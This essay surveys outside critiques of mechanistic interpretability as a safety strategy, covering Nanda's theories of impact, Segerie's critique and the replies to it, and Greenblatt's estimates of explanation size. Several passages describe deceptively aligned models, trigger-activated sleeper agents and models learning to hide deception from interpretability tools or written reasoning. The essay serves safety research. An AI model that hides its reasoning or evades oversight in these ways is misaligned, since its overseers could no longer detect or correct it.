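# Outside Critics of Mechanistic Interpretability's Theory of Impact, and How the Labs Responded

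## Theories of impact, and who the outside critics are

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain what a neural network does by identifying its internal components and the computations those components perform. Many of them do this work because they expect it to make AI safer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, Bereska and Gavves (2024) name that motive as one way the field differs from other approaches to studying networks. Since 2023, several researchers outside the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) have questioned whether the expectation is justified.

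### Looking inside a network

Engineers train a language model by running text through a network of simulated neurons while an automatic procedure adjusts the connections between them until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows. Anyone who has the trained network can read every number in it, including the activations, which are the neurons' outputs on a particular input, but that is far from enough to know what the numbers are for.

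A model asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower may answer "the euro" from a memorised link between the tower and the euro, or it may compute the answer in two steps, from the tower to France and from France to the euro. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, give at best indirect evidence about which it did. In an experiment described by the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's researchers looked at the model's activations instead. They found that a representation of France became active partway through, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with a representation of China, the answer changed to fit China. Finding an intermediate step and changing it to see whether the output changes accordingly is a simple example of mechanistic interpretability.

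France is a *feature* here, meaning a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the network represents internally. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in the activations. The blog's toy example has three neurons, whose average activations over many texts about cats might be (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and activations close to it are evidence that the model is processing something about cats.

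A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses this idea to detect a chosen property from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the property as present if the total passes a threshold. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for a wide range of properties, including whether a headline had run on a front page and whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A probe can show that the activations carry some information, but not how the network computed it or what the network does with it. Critics therefore tend to treat probes as a simpler rival to mechanistic interpretability, even though people in the field use them every day.

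Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per concept, but did not. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so neuron 1 alone would not identify a concept. A hundred neurons give 4,950 such pairs. Not everyone in the field accepts the hypothesis. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq called it "basically not real" in a comment under *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues.

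If superposition is right, researchers have to untangle the combinations, and from 2023 their favoured tool for that was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. One half expands the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the other half has to rebuild the original activations from that list. The dictionaries that Kantamneni and colleagues used for Google's model Gemma-2-9B held from about 16,000 to about a million entries. The entries are unnamed, so researchers use another language model to describe each entry from the texts that activate it. One description produced this way is "Mentions of living rooms".

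Features are the field's basic objects of study. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a circuit might get from "Eiffel Tower" to "France" and then to "euro". Induction is a real, much-studied case. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, certain components raise the probability of B.

A *baseline* is the simpler method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something. Suppose an SAE-based detector spots front-page headlines nine times in ten. To find out whether the SAE adds anything, researchers need to train an ordinary probe on the same headlines and compare the two.

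People in the field disagree about how complete an explanation has to be. Bereska and Gavves describe the aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Work that aims at such a near-complete account is called ambitious interpretability. Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, set a lower bar in the 2023 dialogue, where he said that explaining an important part of a behaviour, or the gist of it, may be enough to be useful. An argument that complete explanations are impossible therefore challenges Bereska and Gavves's version of the field more directly than Nanda's.

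### Nanda's twenty theories

A *theory of impact* is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a reduction in risk from AI. Research can be useful without having one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that interpretability could help where the law requires an explanation for a decision, and could help biologists learn from a model's predictions about proteins. Neither use is a step towards preventing a catastrophe.

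The standard collection of such theories is Nanda's (2022) *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability*. He worked at Anthropic at the time but stressed that the opinions were his own. The list now has 20 arguments, which fall into about five groups.

Four of the twenty theories concern auditing. A lab could inspect a finished model for misaligned goals and deploy it only if confident that it has none, or look for deception in particular. It could also inspect models during training, before they are capable enough to escape notice, and abandon bad training runs early, which saves money and leaves room for more attempts. These theories mainly address deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because its developers are training or watching it, while it pursues other goals. Behavioural tests are weakest in that case. Nanda considered looking for deception a much lower bar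 than a full audit, because he thought it plausible that inspecting random bits of a model would be enough.

Two more theories of impact are about predicting future systems. If researchers understood the principles by which networks work and how these change with scale, they could extrapolate from today's models to later ones, and might foresee sudden jumps in capability.

The six entries in the largest family describe ways interpretability could help other alignment work. Researchers could find out why a model gives a bad answer, not just that it does. Trainers could reward a model for reaching the right output for the right reasons, and could check each stage of a training scheme in which AI systems help to supervise their successors. They could also put an interpretability tool directly into the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce. Aligned AIs of roughly human ability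 could interpret more powerful ones. Another entry, suggested by Tao Lin, is to favour models whose behaviour has a short explanation, to get them to report what they actually know.

Another four theories concern coordination and regulation. Developers who can inspect one another's systems have more reason to trust one another. A documented case of a deceptive model that had seemed aligned might persuade sceptics, or even support a slowdown. Interpreting a system could become part of the due diligence expected before release, and regulators could write rules around audits.

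The last four rest on scientific understanding itself. Nanda borrows an analogy from Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, in which people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood do not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge. The four also include "microscope AI", the proposal to train a system on a hard task, never deploy it, and learn its methods by studying its internals. In one entry, Nanda asks whether understanding black-box systems needs a theory of impact at all.

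It is easy to nod along to any of these, and harder to check that every link in the chain holds. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, tried it for auditing in a comment under Nanda's post. Suppose an audit reveals that a model is dangerous. The lab does not deploy it, and then a less careful developer releases something just as bad. For the audit to have made a difference, people must have been unsure about the danger beforehand, the evidence must have convinced most of them, and the time gained must have mattered. (A year later Shah added that he had undersold auditing, because rivals may feel less pressure to race a lab that they know audits its models deeply.)

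Nanda also had a small discussion group rate the entries out of ten, but told readers not to take the scores seriously. Helping alignment research ranked first and auditing for deception second, while regulation and trust between developers ranked last. He was most interested in a disagreement about when to use interpretability tools. Nanda was hopeful about auditing finished models, because a model gets no feedback about how its internal representations look to an inspector. He doubted that a tool would keep working inside the training loop, where the optimisation would push against it. Others held the reverse view, that pressure from the tool early in training could steer the process away from deceptive models before any were sophisticated enough to beat it.

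In a later comment, Nanda said that he had written the post in one to three hours to collect the arguments he kept hearing, and that he thought some of the theories were much more important than others. He preferred to keep several in mind rather than reason backwards from a single fragile one. The list is therefore not a ranking or a plan, and critics who refute one entry have not refuted a position that Nanda held. But it is awkward to argue against a field whose defenders can always point to nineteen other reasons, which partly explains why its critics have written at such length.

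### Four complaints that often travel together

"Interpretability doesn't work" can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each.

The criticism can mean that **a technique fails**: the explanation it produces is wrong, doesn't hold on a new dataset, or would look much the same for a network with random weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make this criticism of several techniques. An experiment can settle whether a technique fails, without comparing it to other methods.

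It can also mean that the techniques work but **simpler ones work better**. Whether that is true depends on the baseline used for comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with ordinary probes, and Casper (2023) demanded the same kind of test for the whole field in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* and the posts that followed it. A method can perform worse than the baseline even if its explanations are accurate.

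The complaint that **the field receives too much effort** is about people and money, so it depends on what those people would otherwise do. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, thinks that too many junior researchers choose the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published at Stanford, describes a milder version, in which deeper theory can wait because gathering evidence messily takes fewer resources for now. This complaint does not follow from the first two. Greenblatt, for example, doubted that current methods were anywhere near useful but still called the field a reasonable bet for some resources.

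The last charge, which Segerie also makes, is that **the field does harm**. One version is that insights into how networks work help companies build more powerful ones sooner. The other is that the research gives a false sense of control, or serves as safety-washing, meaning that it is presented as safety work but mainly makes AI development look responsible. The first version is hard to reconcile with the claim that the techniques fail, because an insight has to be right to speed up development, while the second is stronger if they fail.

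Distinguishing these criticisms matters because answering one can leave the others unanswered or even strengthen them. If SAEs outperformed every probe, for example, that would answer the complaint about simpler methods but strengthen the worry about more powerful models.

### The critics

Outside critics here are people who did not work at a frontier lab when their criticism appeared. Casper was a doctoral student at MIT, according to Filan (2023), who introduced him on the podcast AXRP a few months after the sequence began. Segerie taught at EffiSciences, which ran training camps in AI safety. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has done its own interpretability research, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit.

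| Critic | Employer at the time | Date | Main claim | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | MIT | February 2023 | Interpretability has produced few tools that help engineers with real problems | Simpler methods work better |
| Segerie | EffiSciences | August 2023 | Whatever the safety goal, it is probably better to pursue it without interpretability | Simpler methods work better; too much effort; harm |
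| Greenblatt | Redwood Research | December 2023 | Current work explains too little of what models do, and no plausible story leads from it to catching deception | Techniques fall short |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | MIT (three of the five authors) | February 2025 | SAEs give probes no consistent advantage over simpler methods | Simpler methods work better |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Center for AI Safety (Hendrycks) | May 2025 | Over a decade of work has returned almost nothing, and funders should scale it down | Techniques fail; too much effort |

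The line between outside and inside is less clear than the table suggests. Nanda is a co-author of the MIT-led study, and Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with staff of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The unease also extends beyond the table's five rows. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues, who want the field to succeed, report mounting concern that much of the field's work has had no practical impact. They attribute the problem to how researchers evaluate their methods rather than to the methods themselves.

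## The argument that other methods do each job better

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on 17 August 2023. He began it as a critique of Nanda's twenty theories and ended up questioning how much of the AI safety community's effort should go into interpretability. He warned readers that he had leaned towards overly strong claims to give them specific points to dispute, and that nobody held some of the ideas he attacked. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic disputed some of his points in the comments. Around the start of 2025, he graded his own claims in a review for LessWrong, a forum that reassesses older posts each year.

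Segerie's central claim is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Supporting that claim for a particular job requires comparing interpretability with the alternatives, which might do the job even worse. Segerie often shows only that interpretability does the job badly and assumes that the alternatives do it better. The best replies challenge that assumption. Some of his objections give a reason why looking inside a network cannot do the job, while others say only that he doesn't see how it would.

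### Predicting future systems

Nanda's example of how interpretability might help predict future systems was induction. Models acquire this ability abruptly during training, at about the time the components responsible for it, called induction heads, form.

Segerie replies that interpretability did not discover that jump. Researchers already measure a model's error throughout training, and they could see the change by having the model copy a random series of tokens (words or pieces of words), which it could do only later in training. Examining the model's internals added only that the jump coincides with the appearance of induction heads. He makes the same argument about grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers noticed this before they examined the networks' internals. Segerie asked for counterexamples,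 and the main replies from the labs offered none.

This argument rests on the field's record, and its description of that record is hard to fault. He gives less evidence for the alternatives. He recommends reading conference papers, and points out that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell but a rival, Imagen, could two months later, and that nobody needed to examine the internals of either model to find this out. But nobody in this example predicted the change, since people learned that image generators could spell only when one did.

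One commenter objected that no one expects today's tools to predict the future, since researchers barely know what a feature is. In the commenter's view, the theory is about what researchers could do if they fully understood a system like GPT-4. That is a fair reading of Nanda, though it postpones the benefit until ambitious interpretability has largely succeeded. In his review, Segerie kept the claim because he still knew of no case in which interpretability had reliably predicted future systems.

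### Auditing for deception

Segerie thinks detecting deception is the main reason people do this research. He starts with Nanda's suggestion that inspecting random parts of a model might be enough to detect it. Researchers had worked out one circuit in GPT-2, a small early language model, that helps it finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Segerie doesn't see how understanding this circuit helps anyone catch a deceptive model.

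Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, called that passage a strawman. That was unfair, because the phrase about random bits is Nanda's own. Ngo's better complaint was that much of the essay has the form "I don't see how", and nobody can see how to do something before someone has invented the technique. Segerie did not explain why random inspection couldn't work, though Nanda hadn't explained how it would.

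Elsewhere Segerie does give reasons, two of them taken from Evan Hubinger, who heads Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic. Hubinger had ranked interpretability techniques on a scale of eight levels and held that only the top two would help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two. That rating shows how far the field had to go in 2023, but it doesn't show that the field can't get there.

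The other, more serious reason is that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. It might have concluded that doing what an overseer wants is generally a good way to gain influence, without any plan for what to do once the overseer is gone. Hubinger compares it to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for the jungle but would still do something if it woke up in one. An inspector could read such a model correctly and find no plot, only reasoning about influence, which would look much less incriminating.

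Segerie adds some points from a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, though Segerie doesn't fully accept all of them. Training a model to avoid thoughts that a tool can detect also selects for thoughts that the tool can't detect. The model's concepts may have no human equivalent. Some of what makes a system dangerous may also lie outside the network. For example, an agent might follow instructions from a recipe book, so an inspector would need to read the book too.

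Even correctly identifying a bad model may not be enough. Segerie quotes the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, who pointed out that if a lab discards the model without understanding what went wrong, the next one is likely to go wrong in the same way.

Segerie listed alternatives to interpretability that he thought were neglected: attacking models with adversarial prompts, checking their answers for consistency, and building small models that deceive on purpose in order to study them. He expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, ordinary prompting would have played a larger part than interpretability. He put most hope in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in words before it answers. He didn't believe that a network could work out a takeover in a single pass from input to output, so he expected that the first human-level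 systems would have to write down much of their plan, where people could read it. Fabien Roger, who had set out this hypothesis in detail, gave it a 20% chance of being true, while Segerie gave it about 60%.

One of the longer comments disputes the comparison. It is almost certainly Hubinger's, since its writer says that Segerie quotes him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability tools. He writes that Segerie left out his view that the other methods are even harder. He argues that building deceptive models to study them doesn't tell developers how to train deception out of a real one, and that a model doesn't have to write its deception down legibly. Even if it did, training it to stop might just teach it to hide the deception better. Interpretability might instead let developers select for the kind of thinking they want.

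Hubinger's comment doesn't address a problem with the last step. Training a model against what a tool detects in its activations could teach it to disguise those too, as Yudkowsky argued, and Nanda doubts the use of tools in the training loop for the same reason. Hubinger's argument therefore depends on activations being harder to disguise than text. That is plausible as long as developers only inspect the activations, as Nanda argued about finished models, but much of the advantage disappears once they select models based on what they find.

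Hubinger also expected that good safety evaluations would need interpretability, which would matter a great deal if governments came to rely on evaluations. Segerie had observed that auditors prompt models and judge their answers. Both can be right, since behavioural tests may be enough for current models but fail on a model that knows when it is being tested.

In his review, Segerie called "out of reach" a little too strong. He had been very surprised that simple linear probes on the activations could detect coming misbehaviour in Anthropic's "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. But he wanted to know whether the probes would also work on a model that had not been trained to be harmful. The first major audits of deception had still come from behavioural work, including a demonstration by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, that used only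 prompts. He now preferred to say that auditing for deception is *currently* much simpler without interpretability. This claim is much easier to defend than the original, but it describes the start of 2025, before the labs' later audits.

### Checking a list of features

Enumerative safety is the plan to list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones. Segerie recommended his critique of this plan to readers who had only two minutes, and said it was the part he was most confident in.

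He objects first that the check itself makes little sense. If a feature deep in an image model seems to represent guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising a dangerous gun. People fear abilities of the whole system, such as hacking, flattering its users or knowing its own situation. Knowledge of its situation probably consists of harmless pieces, such as the date, the location and what the user needs, and a developer who deleted them would have a worse product. A system might even deceive people through the way its parts interact with one another and with the world, although none of those parts is deceptive.

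This is the best argument in the essay because it doesn't depend on how good the tools are. Someone with a perfect list of features still wouldn't know which ones to remove. The argument is weaker against researchers who can also trace what a feature leads to, since they could distinguish a gun feature that produces the label "gun" from one that produces advice to buy a gun. Segerie considered this reply when he discussed Chris Olah's plans for the field, and dismissed it as enumerative safety restated with circuits in place of features. That seems too quick to me, because a circuit shows what the model does with the feature, which is missing from the gun example. Checking circuits would still miss danger that comes only from many circuits together, or from the model's surroundings.

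His second objection is that nobody could complete the list. Researchers had not agreed on what a feature is, and because of superposition they can't go through the neurons one at a time. They would have to check combinations of neurons, or every direction in the activations, and no computer could get through those. People had also spent years labelling neurons in vision models automatically, without changing how engineers make such models safer. One commenter answered that biologists still argue about what "gene" and "species" mean, and have learned a great deal with both concepts anyway. (Greenblatt thought that the explanation would be too long even if researchers could produce it.)

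Dmitry's later post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, is the most developed reply. He agrees that understanding every neuron in a network is neither likely nor desirable, but doubts that safety requires it. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations in its steel, because the small-scale details affect the large scale only through a few quantities that engineers understand. If large-scale behaviour in networks depends on small-scale details in a similarly limited way, deception would be a large-scale behaviour. Only a handful of such behaviours might be active at any one word, and checking each word for deception could take little computation. Dmitry doesn't claim that networks work this way, and gives none of his scenarios more than a 50% chance. He offers them as counterexamples to the view that interpretability can't work at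 all. They only need to be plausible to serve that purpose, but they do little to rebut Segerie's more modest claim that other methods are more promising.

Segerie lost the most confidence in the second objection. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had worked much better than he expected, after friends of his had tried the idea without success, and he now allowed that enumerative safety could be an endgame for the field. But he said that SAEs captured only about 65% of the variation in the activations, so a model rebuilt from them would be very poor. He also said that someone who trained an SAE on a sleeper agent, using only text without the trigger, would find no deception feature. He kept the first objection almost unchanged, arguing that an inspector who finds a feature for lies can't tell from it whether the model knows about lies, is able to lie or is actually lying. Others have directly tested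 a separate question, whether SAEs beat simpler methods.

### Reverse engineering and steering

Segerie considers several forms that a finished piece of reverse engineering could take and finds a problem with each. If it were a readable computer program with GPT-4's abilities, writing it would take more than human intelligence, and people could then improve the program in dangerous ways. If it were an explanation in ordinary language, he doesn't know whether it should cover each word, each sentence or each paragraph. If it were a map of the model's abilities, it might show that the model can code and hack, but ordinary tests already reveal this.

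The last of these is an argument about better alternatives, and it holds for any ability that testers can bring out with a prompt, but not for abilities that a model conceals, which auditors most want to find. Segerie answers that interpretability experiments nearly always begin with prompts that produce the behaviour, so researchers have to find the behaviour first. That was a limit of the methods of the time. He raises his point about ordinary language only as a question.

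He also reviewed the field's results so far. He estimated that the diagram of the Mary and John circuit would take a three-hour video to explain. The diagram covers the choice of a single word, and it shows why GPT-2 ranks "Mary" above "John" but not why those two names are the candidates. In a second example, researchers studied induction in a model with only two layers. After refining their hypothesis four times, they could account for 86% of the model's performance, by the measure they used.

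Segerie grants that networks are easier to study than brains, since researchers can save every activation and change whatever they like. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the same comparison but is optimistic, arguing that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists, who seem undaunted by a harder system. The comparison doesn't establish how long the work will take. Segerie reported little progress on reverse engineering by early 2025, when he still considered the Mary and John circuit roughly the most interesting one found in a language model.

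Segerie was more favourable to a less demanding idea called retargeting the search. If researchers could find the part of a system that represents its goal, they could change the goal without understanding the rest of the system. Segerie called this promising and cited work on a maze-solving network. But he doubted that steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations, counted as interpretability, or that it achieved much more than a well-written prompt. The alignment researcher Abram Demski read the essay to see whether he would change his mind about doing interpretability, and reported that he mostly hadn't. His plan was closest to retargeting, which he thought Segerie had barely criticised.

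Segerie later decided that he had been overconfident about steering, and that representation engineering, which changes patterns spread over many neurons, might give people better control of models. This concession gives mechanistic interpretability only limited support, because representation engineers don't first explain the parts. A more relevant example in his review comes from developers at Sieve, who reported using SAEs to control a model on a real task, with prompts of more than 10,000 tokens and almost no side effects on other prompts. They claimed that their method beat prompting and fine-tuning. Segerie found this interesting but warned that it might still be a toy example.

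### Learning from a model's internals

Segerie saw little promise in microscope AI because he thought interpretability had been mostly useless for discovering facts about the world. His main example was a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. The researchers had looked inside it for concepts that an existing chess engine used. They learned when AlphaZero picks up human ideas, but nothing new about chess. Go players learn from Go programs by watching them play. He also didn't expect anyone to learn category theory, a branch of mathematics, by reverse-engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao.

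Segerie backed this up with an argument he called fuzzy. If a piece of knowledge is written down somewhere, people can look it up. If it isn't, somebody has to experiment or explore to find it, and a system that does so is an agent, not a microscope. The remaining possibility is that the knowledge is hidden in the training data and a network absorbs it just by learning to predict, but he thought this would take a dangerously capable network.

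The second step doesn't hold, because a system can explore during training and people can study it afterwards without letting it act further. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and what it learned stays in the network when the games stop. Segerie could fairly reply with a different objection, that building the agent at all is the risky part.

The best counterexample also comes from AlphaZero. In 2023, Schut and colleagues searched its internals for concepts that affected how well it played, then taught them to skilled chess players. According to Casper, whose summary Segerie quotes in his review, the players learned useful new concepts, and it may have been hard to help them in any other way. Casper, though a critic of the field, thought this was perhaps the most impressive interpretability research so far.

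Segerie called the paper very cool but had reservations. He saw it as detailed behavioural analysis with some guidance from the internals, expected general-purpose AI systems to teach people such concepts directly before long, and noted that AlphaZero is an agent, unlike the pure microscope Olah had in mind. He can use the last point to defend his criticism of Olah's proposal, but not his broader doubt that people could learn anything radically new from a network's internals, and his expectation about AI teachers is a forecast. The study is one success in a board game with exact rules, where players can check whether a new idea helps them win, but it is the kind of case he had said he didn't expect.

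### Basic science without a stated use

Segerie asks how researchers would get from today's work to each proposed benefit. Ngo thought this was the wrong way to judge new science. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. To Ngo, interpretability seemed the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that was reason enough to do it. He thought alignment researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want and too little pursuing questions that offer quick empirical feedback.

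Segerie answered that this argument could justify any research programme, since any of them can promise unforeseeable benefits. People still have to compare programmes by their difficulties. Ngo replied that researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where they can test ideas quickly, and he thought interpretability met this criterion. He added that if this wasn't concrete enough for Segerie, then Segerie's standard would have ruled out almost all great science.

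Ngo's criterion excludes some things, but it picks out good science, and Segerie was asking about safety. A commenter illustrated the difference with superconductors. Someone who wants to manufacture more of them might start by trying to understand how they work. But they might never find a theory, and even with one, designing a better material would still be hard. People also improve superconductors by trial and error. Similarly, engineers could understand a network very well and still not know how to build a safe one.

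Another commenter, interstice, replied to Ngo that anyone who wants a principled theory of deep learning could work on one directly, for example on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. Interstice saw interpretability as collecting observations, and argued that a theory should guide which ones researchers collect. Ngo answered that such theories are hard to connect to the real world, and that an earlier one, statistical learning theory, had not helped predict the success of deep networks.

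A third participant in that exchange brought up a network that researchers had trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network held a representation of the board, and when researchers altered the representation, the network's predictions changed. Nobody would have expected this from the leading theories. Segerie had mentioned the same result as useful for outreach, but wondered whether seeing that the network played well was enough. It isn't enough for a theorist, because a network might play well in several ways, and this experiment narrowed them down. The result is a fair example of the understanding that Ngo had in mind, although nobody in the exchange identified a safety use for it.

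### New capacities for other methods

Rohin Shah, then at Google DeepMind, answered a different part of the essay, in which Segerie had asked the interpretability teams at DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected to achieve. Speaking only for himself, Shah described the work as a bet on new "affordances", or new things people would be able to do, which they could then build into other alignment methods.

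His first example was debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. If each system could make claims about what topics the other was "thinking about", and the judge could check them, the debaters could criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Shah admitted it was unclear how much this adds to ordinary cross-examination. Interpretability might also find which considerations a model's decision depends on, so that testers could build situations where the model is likely to go wrong. After a dangerous failure, it might show whether the model had been deceptive or had not known a relevant fact.

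Segerie compared interpretability with debate, adversarial testing and other methods as if a developer had to choose between them. If interpretability makes those methods work better, his central claim is weaker, because the right comparison is then between, for example, adversarial training with interpretability and adversarial training without it.

Shah was thinking of a Redwood Research project that tried to build a very reliable classifier for descriptions of injuries. Redwood gave its human testers a tool that marked the words with the most influence on the classifier's output, so that they could rewrite passages to fool it. Segerie had read the same project as a disappointment. After Redwood trained the classifier on the examples that testers had found, they needed 26 minutes to find a new one with the tool, up from 13, but Redwood had hoped for an improvement of several orders of magnitude.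 The two readings are compatible, because the tool helped people attack the classifier, as intended, while training on the attacks made the classifier only a little harder to fool. But the tool used a much simpler technique than anything in mechanistic interpretability, and Shah could only hope that the more detailed methods would be more helpful.

Shah conceded much of what Segerie claimed about the state of the tools in 2023. He had become less excited about working out circuits by hand for small algorithmic tasks, because researchers kept using the same well-tested techniques. He preferred to apply interpretability to practical tasks, though he didn't necessarily expect it to beat other methods there yet. A practical task tests researchers' understanding of a model, because they fail at the task if they have misunderstood the model.

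Segerie had also objected that interpretability could help people build more powerful AI, and that models trained against a tool might learn to fool it. Shah replied that both objections seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models, so he couldn't see which alignment work Segerie would prefer his team to do. Shah added that if Segerie wanted a very long pause in AI development, he should have written "against almost every theory of impact of alignment".

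Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and had chosen interpretability as a narrower target to practise his writing on. Nanda later said he largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's replies, but did not answer the essay point by point.

### Coordination and the junior researchers

Segerie believes that people will survive advanced AI if they coordinate well enough, but that no amount of interpretability can guarantee survival. Shah's reply brings out this premise, which has little to do with how well interpretability works. Segerie therefore responds to Nanda's theories about trust between developers, regulation and changing the culture of the field in nearly the same way, by saying that those who want coordination should work on coordination. He thought that a short public statement on AI risk signed by experts had done more for coordination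 than interpretability probably ever would.

He wanted DeepMind and OpenAI to use their prestige for technical work that supports governance, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and to leave interpretability to people outside the labs. In his review he felt vindicated, judging that the labs' published safety policies and evaluations had done much more to reduce risk than their interpretability research. He doesn't say how he would measure either effect.

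Two figures support the claim about junior researchers. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons also drew about three times as many participants as the same organisation's other technical hackathons. Segerie admitted that he had steered too many students into the field himself, and said that it attracts people with a background in mathematics or machine learning who don't ask many questions about its purpose.

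The organiser of that round of ARENA objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants picked interpretability partly because they had spent time around people doing it. He himself had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If his case is typical, people steered away from interpretability would not always move into work that Segerie prefers. Ngo, however, agreed that junior researchers were probably giving the field too much weight, and the organiser acknowledged that his programme might have done so too. This part of the essay met the least resistance, and it doesn't depend on the central claim, since a field that deserves support can still attract too many beginners.

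### Segerie's own grades

For his review, Segerie marked each claim with a range for how likely he was to have been right.

| Claim in the 2023 essay | Chance that he was right, in his own view |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems | over 90% |
| Reverse engineering has no clear route to success | over 90% |
| The field needs a more diverse mix of research | over 90% |
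| Calling a single feature dangerous makes little sense | 70–90% |
| Microscope AI is not a promising approach | 70–90% |
| Interpretability can't audit models for deception | 30–70% |
| Nobody could list all of a model's features | 30–70% |
| Steering is little more than another kind of prompting | 30–70% |
| Whatever the goal, it is probably better to pursue it without interpretability | 30–70% |

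The last row is the central claim, and its grade is lower than his comments on it suggest. He still called it basically right, because he couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat the classical methods at a practical goal outside toy problems. But he wasn't confident this would last, and Sieve's reported result may already have been an exception, if it holds up. He also said he should have been more charitable about the value of simply understanding how models work, which is close to what Ngo had told him.

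Testing whether one method does a job better than another requires trying both on the same job, which Segerie didn't do in 2023. The closest he came was two hackathons on spurious correlations, which are misleading patterns that models pick up from training data. He strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability, but none did. He admitted that this was weak evidence.

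## The argument that a useful explanation would be too large

Some critics think a model contains so much that people couldn't use a full explanation of it and couldn't trust a short one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that researchers would have to explain nearly all of a model before their work became useful. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that an explanation short enough to grasp would leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

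### How much Greenblatt wants explained

In a comment under Segerie's essay, Greenblatt wrote that bottom-up interpretability probably had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and was very far from doing so. In bottom-up work, researchers match small components, such as neurons and circuits, to the steps of an algorithm people can follow, then build up an understanding of the whole model. Greenblatt exempted top-down methods, which start from a model's behaviour or from broad patterns in its activations, because he could see how they might help without explaining so much.

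His test of success is whether researchers can almost always understand a randomly chosen part of a model very well on its own. The random choice matters because researchers usually publish explanations of parts that looked promising to begin with. After explaining the parts, researchers would combine the explanations to answer questions such as whether the model is deceptively aligned.

By "very well" Greenblatt meant that the explanation accounts for 90% of the "bits of optimization" that training applied to the part, a rough measure of how much training shaped it. For a whole model, he said, this would mean that someone who understood 90% of it could build another that worked as well as the original would have if trained with only 90% of the computing power. He added that the missing 10% must not be predictably more important than the rest.

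Even a successful explanation would be long. Human concepts shorten it, but Greenblatt guessed that they would make it at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), he arrived at 100 million words or 200,000 pages, as a minimum. The calculation runs as follows:

- A trillion parameters at one bit each make a trillion bits.
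- An explanation 1,000 times shorter has a billion bits.
- At 10 bits a word, that is 100 million words.
- At 500 words a page, that is 200,000 pages.

Greenblatt stated his assumption of 10 bits per word, but his total also depends on an assumption he didn't state, of one bit per parameter. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, which would give 1.6 billion words, or 3.2 million pages. One bit might still be a reasonable guess at how much *useful* information a parameter holds, since engineers can often round parameters quite coarsely without much harm. Greenblatt didn't make that argument, though he did say "at least".

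In April 2024 he made another estimate, this time for a 10-terabyte model. He expected a full manual to be about as long as 10 million copies of *Moby Dick*, or perhaps 100,000 copies with the help of human concepts. *Moby Dick* has about 200,000 words, so the shorter manual would have around 20 billion. That is 200 times his first figure, although the model is only a few times larger.

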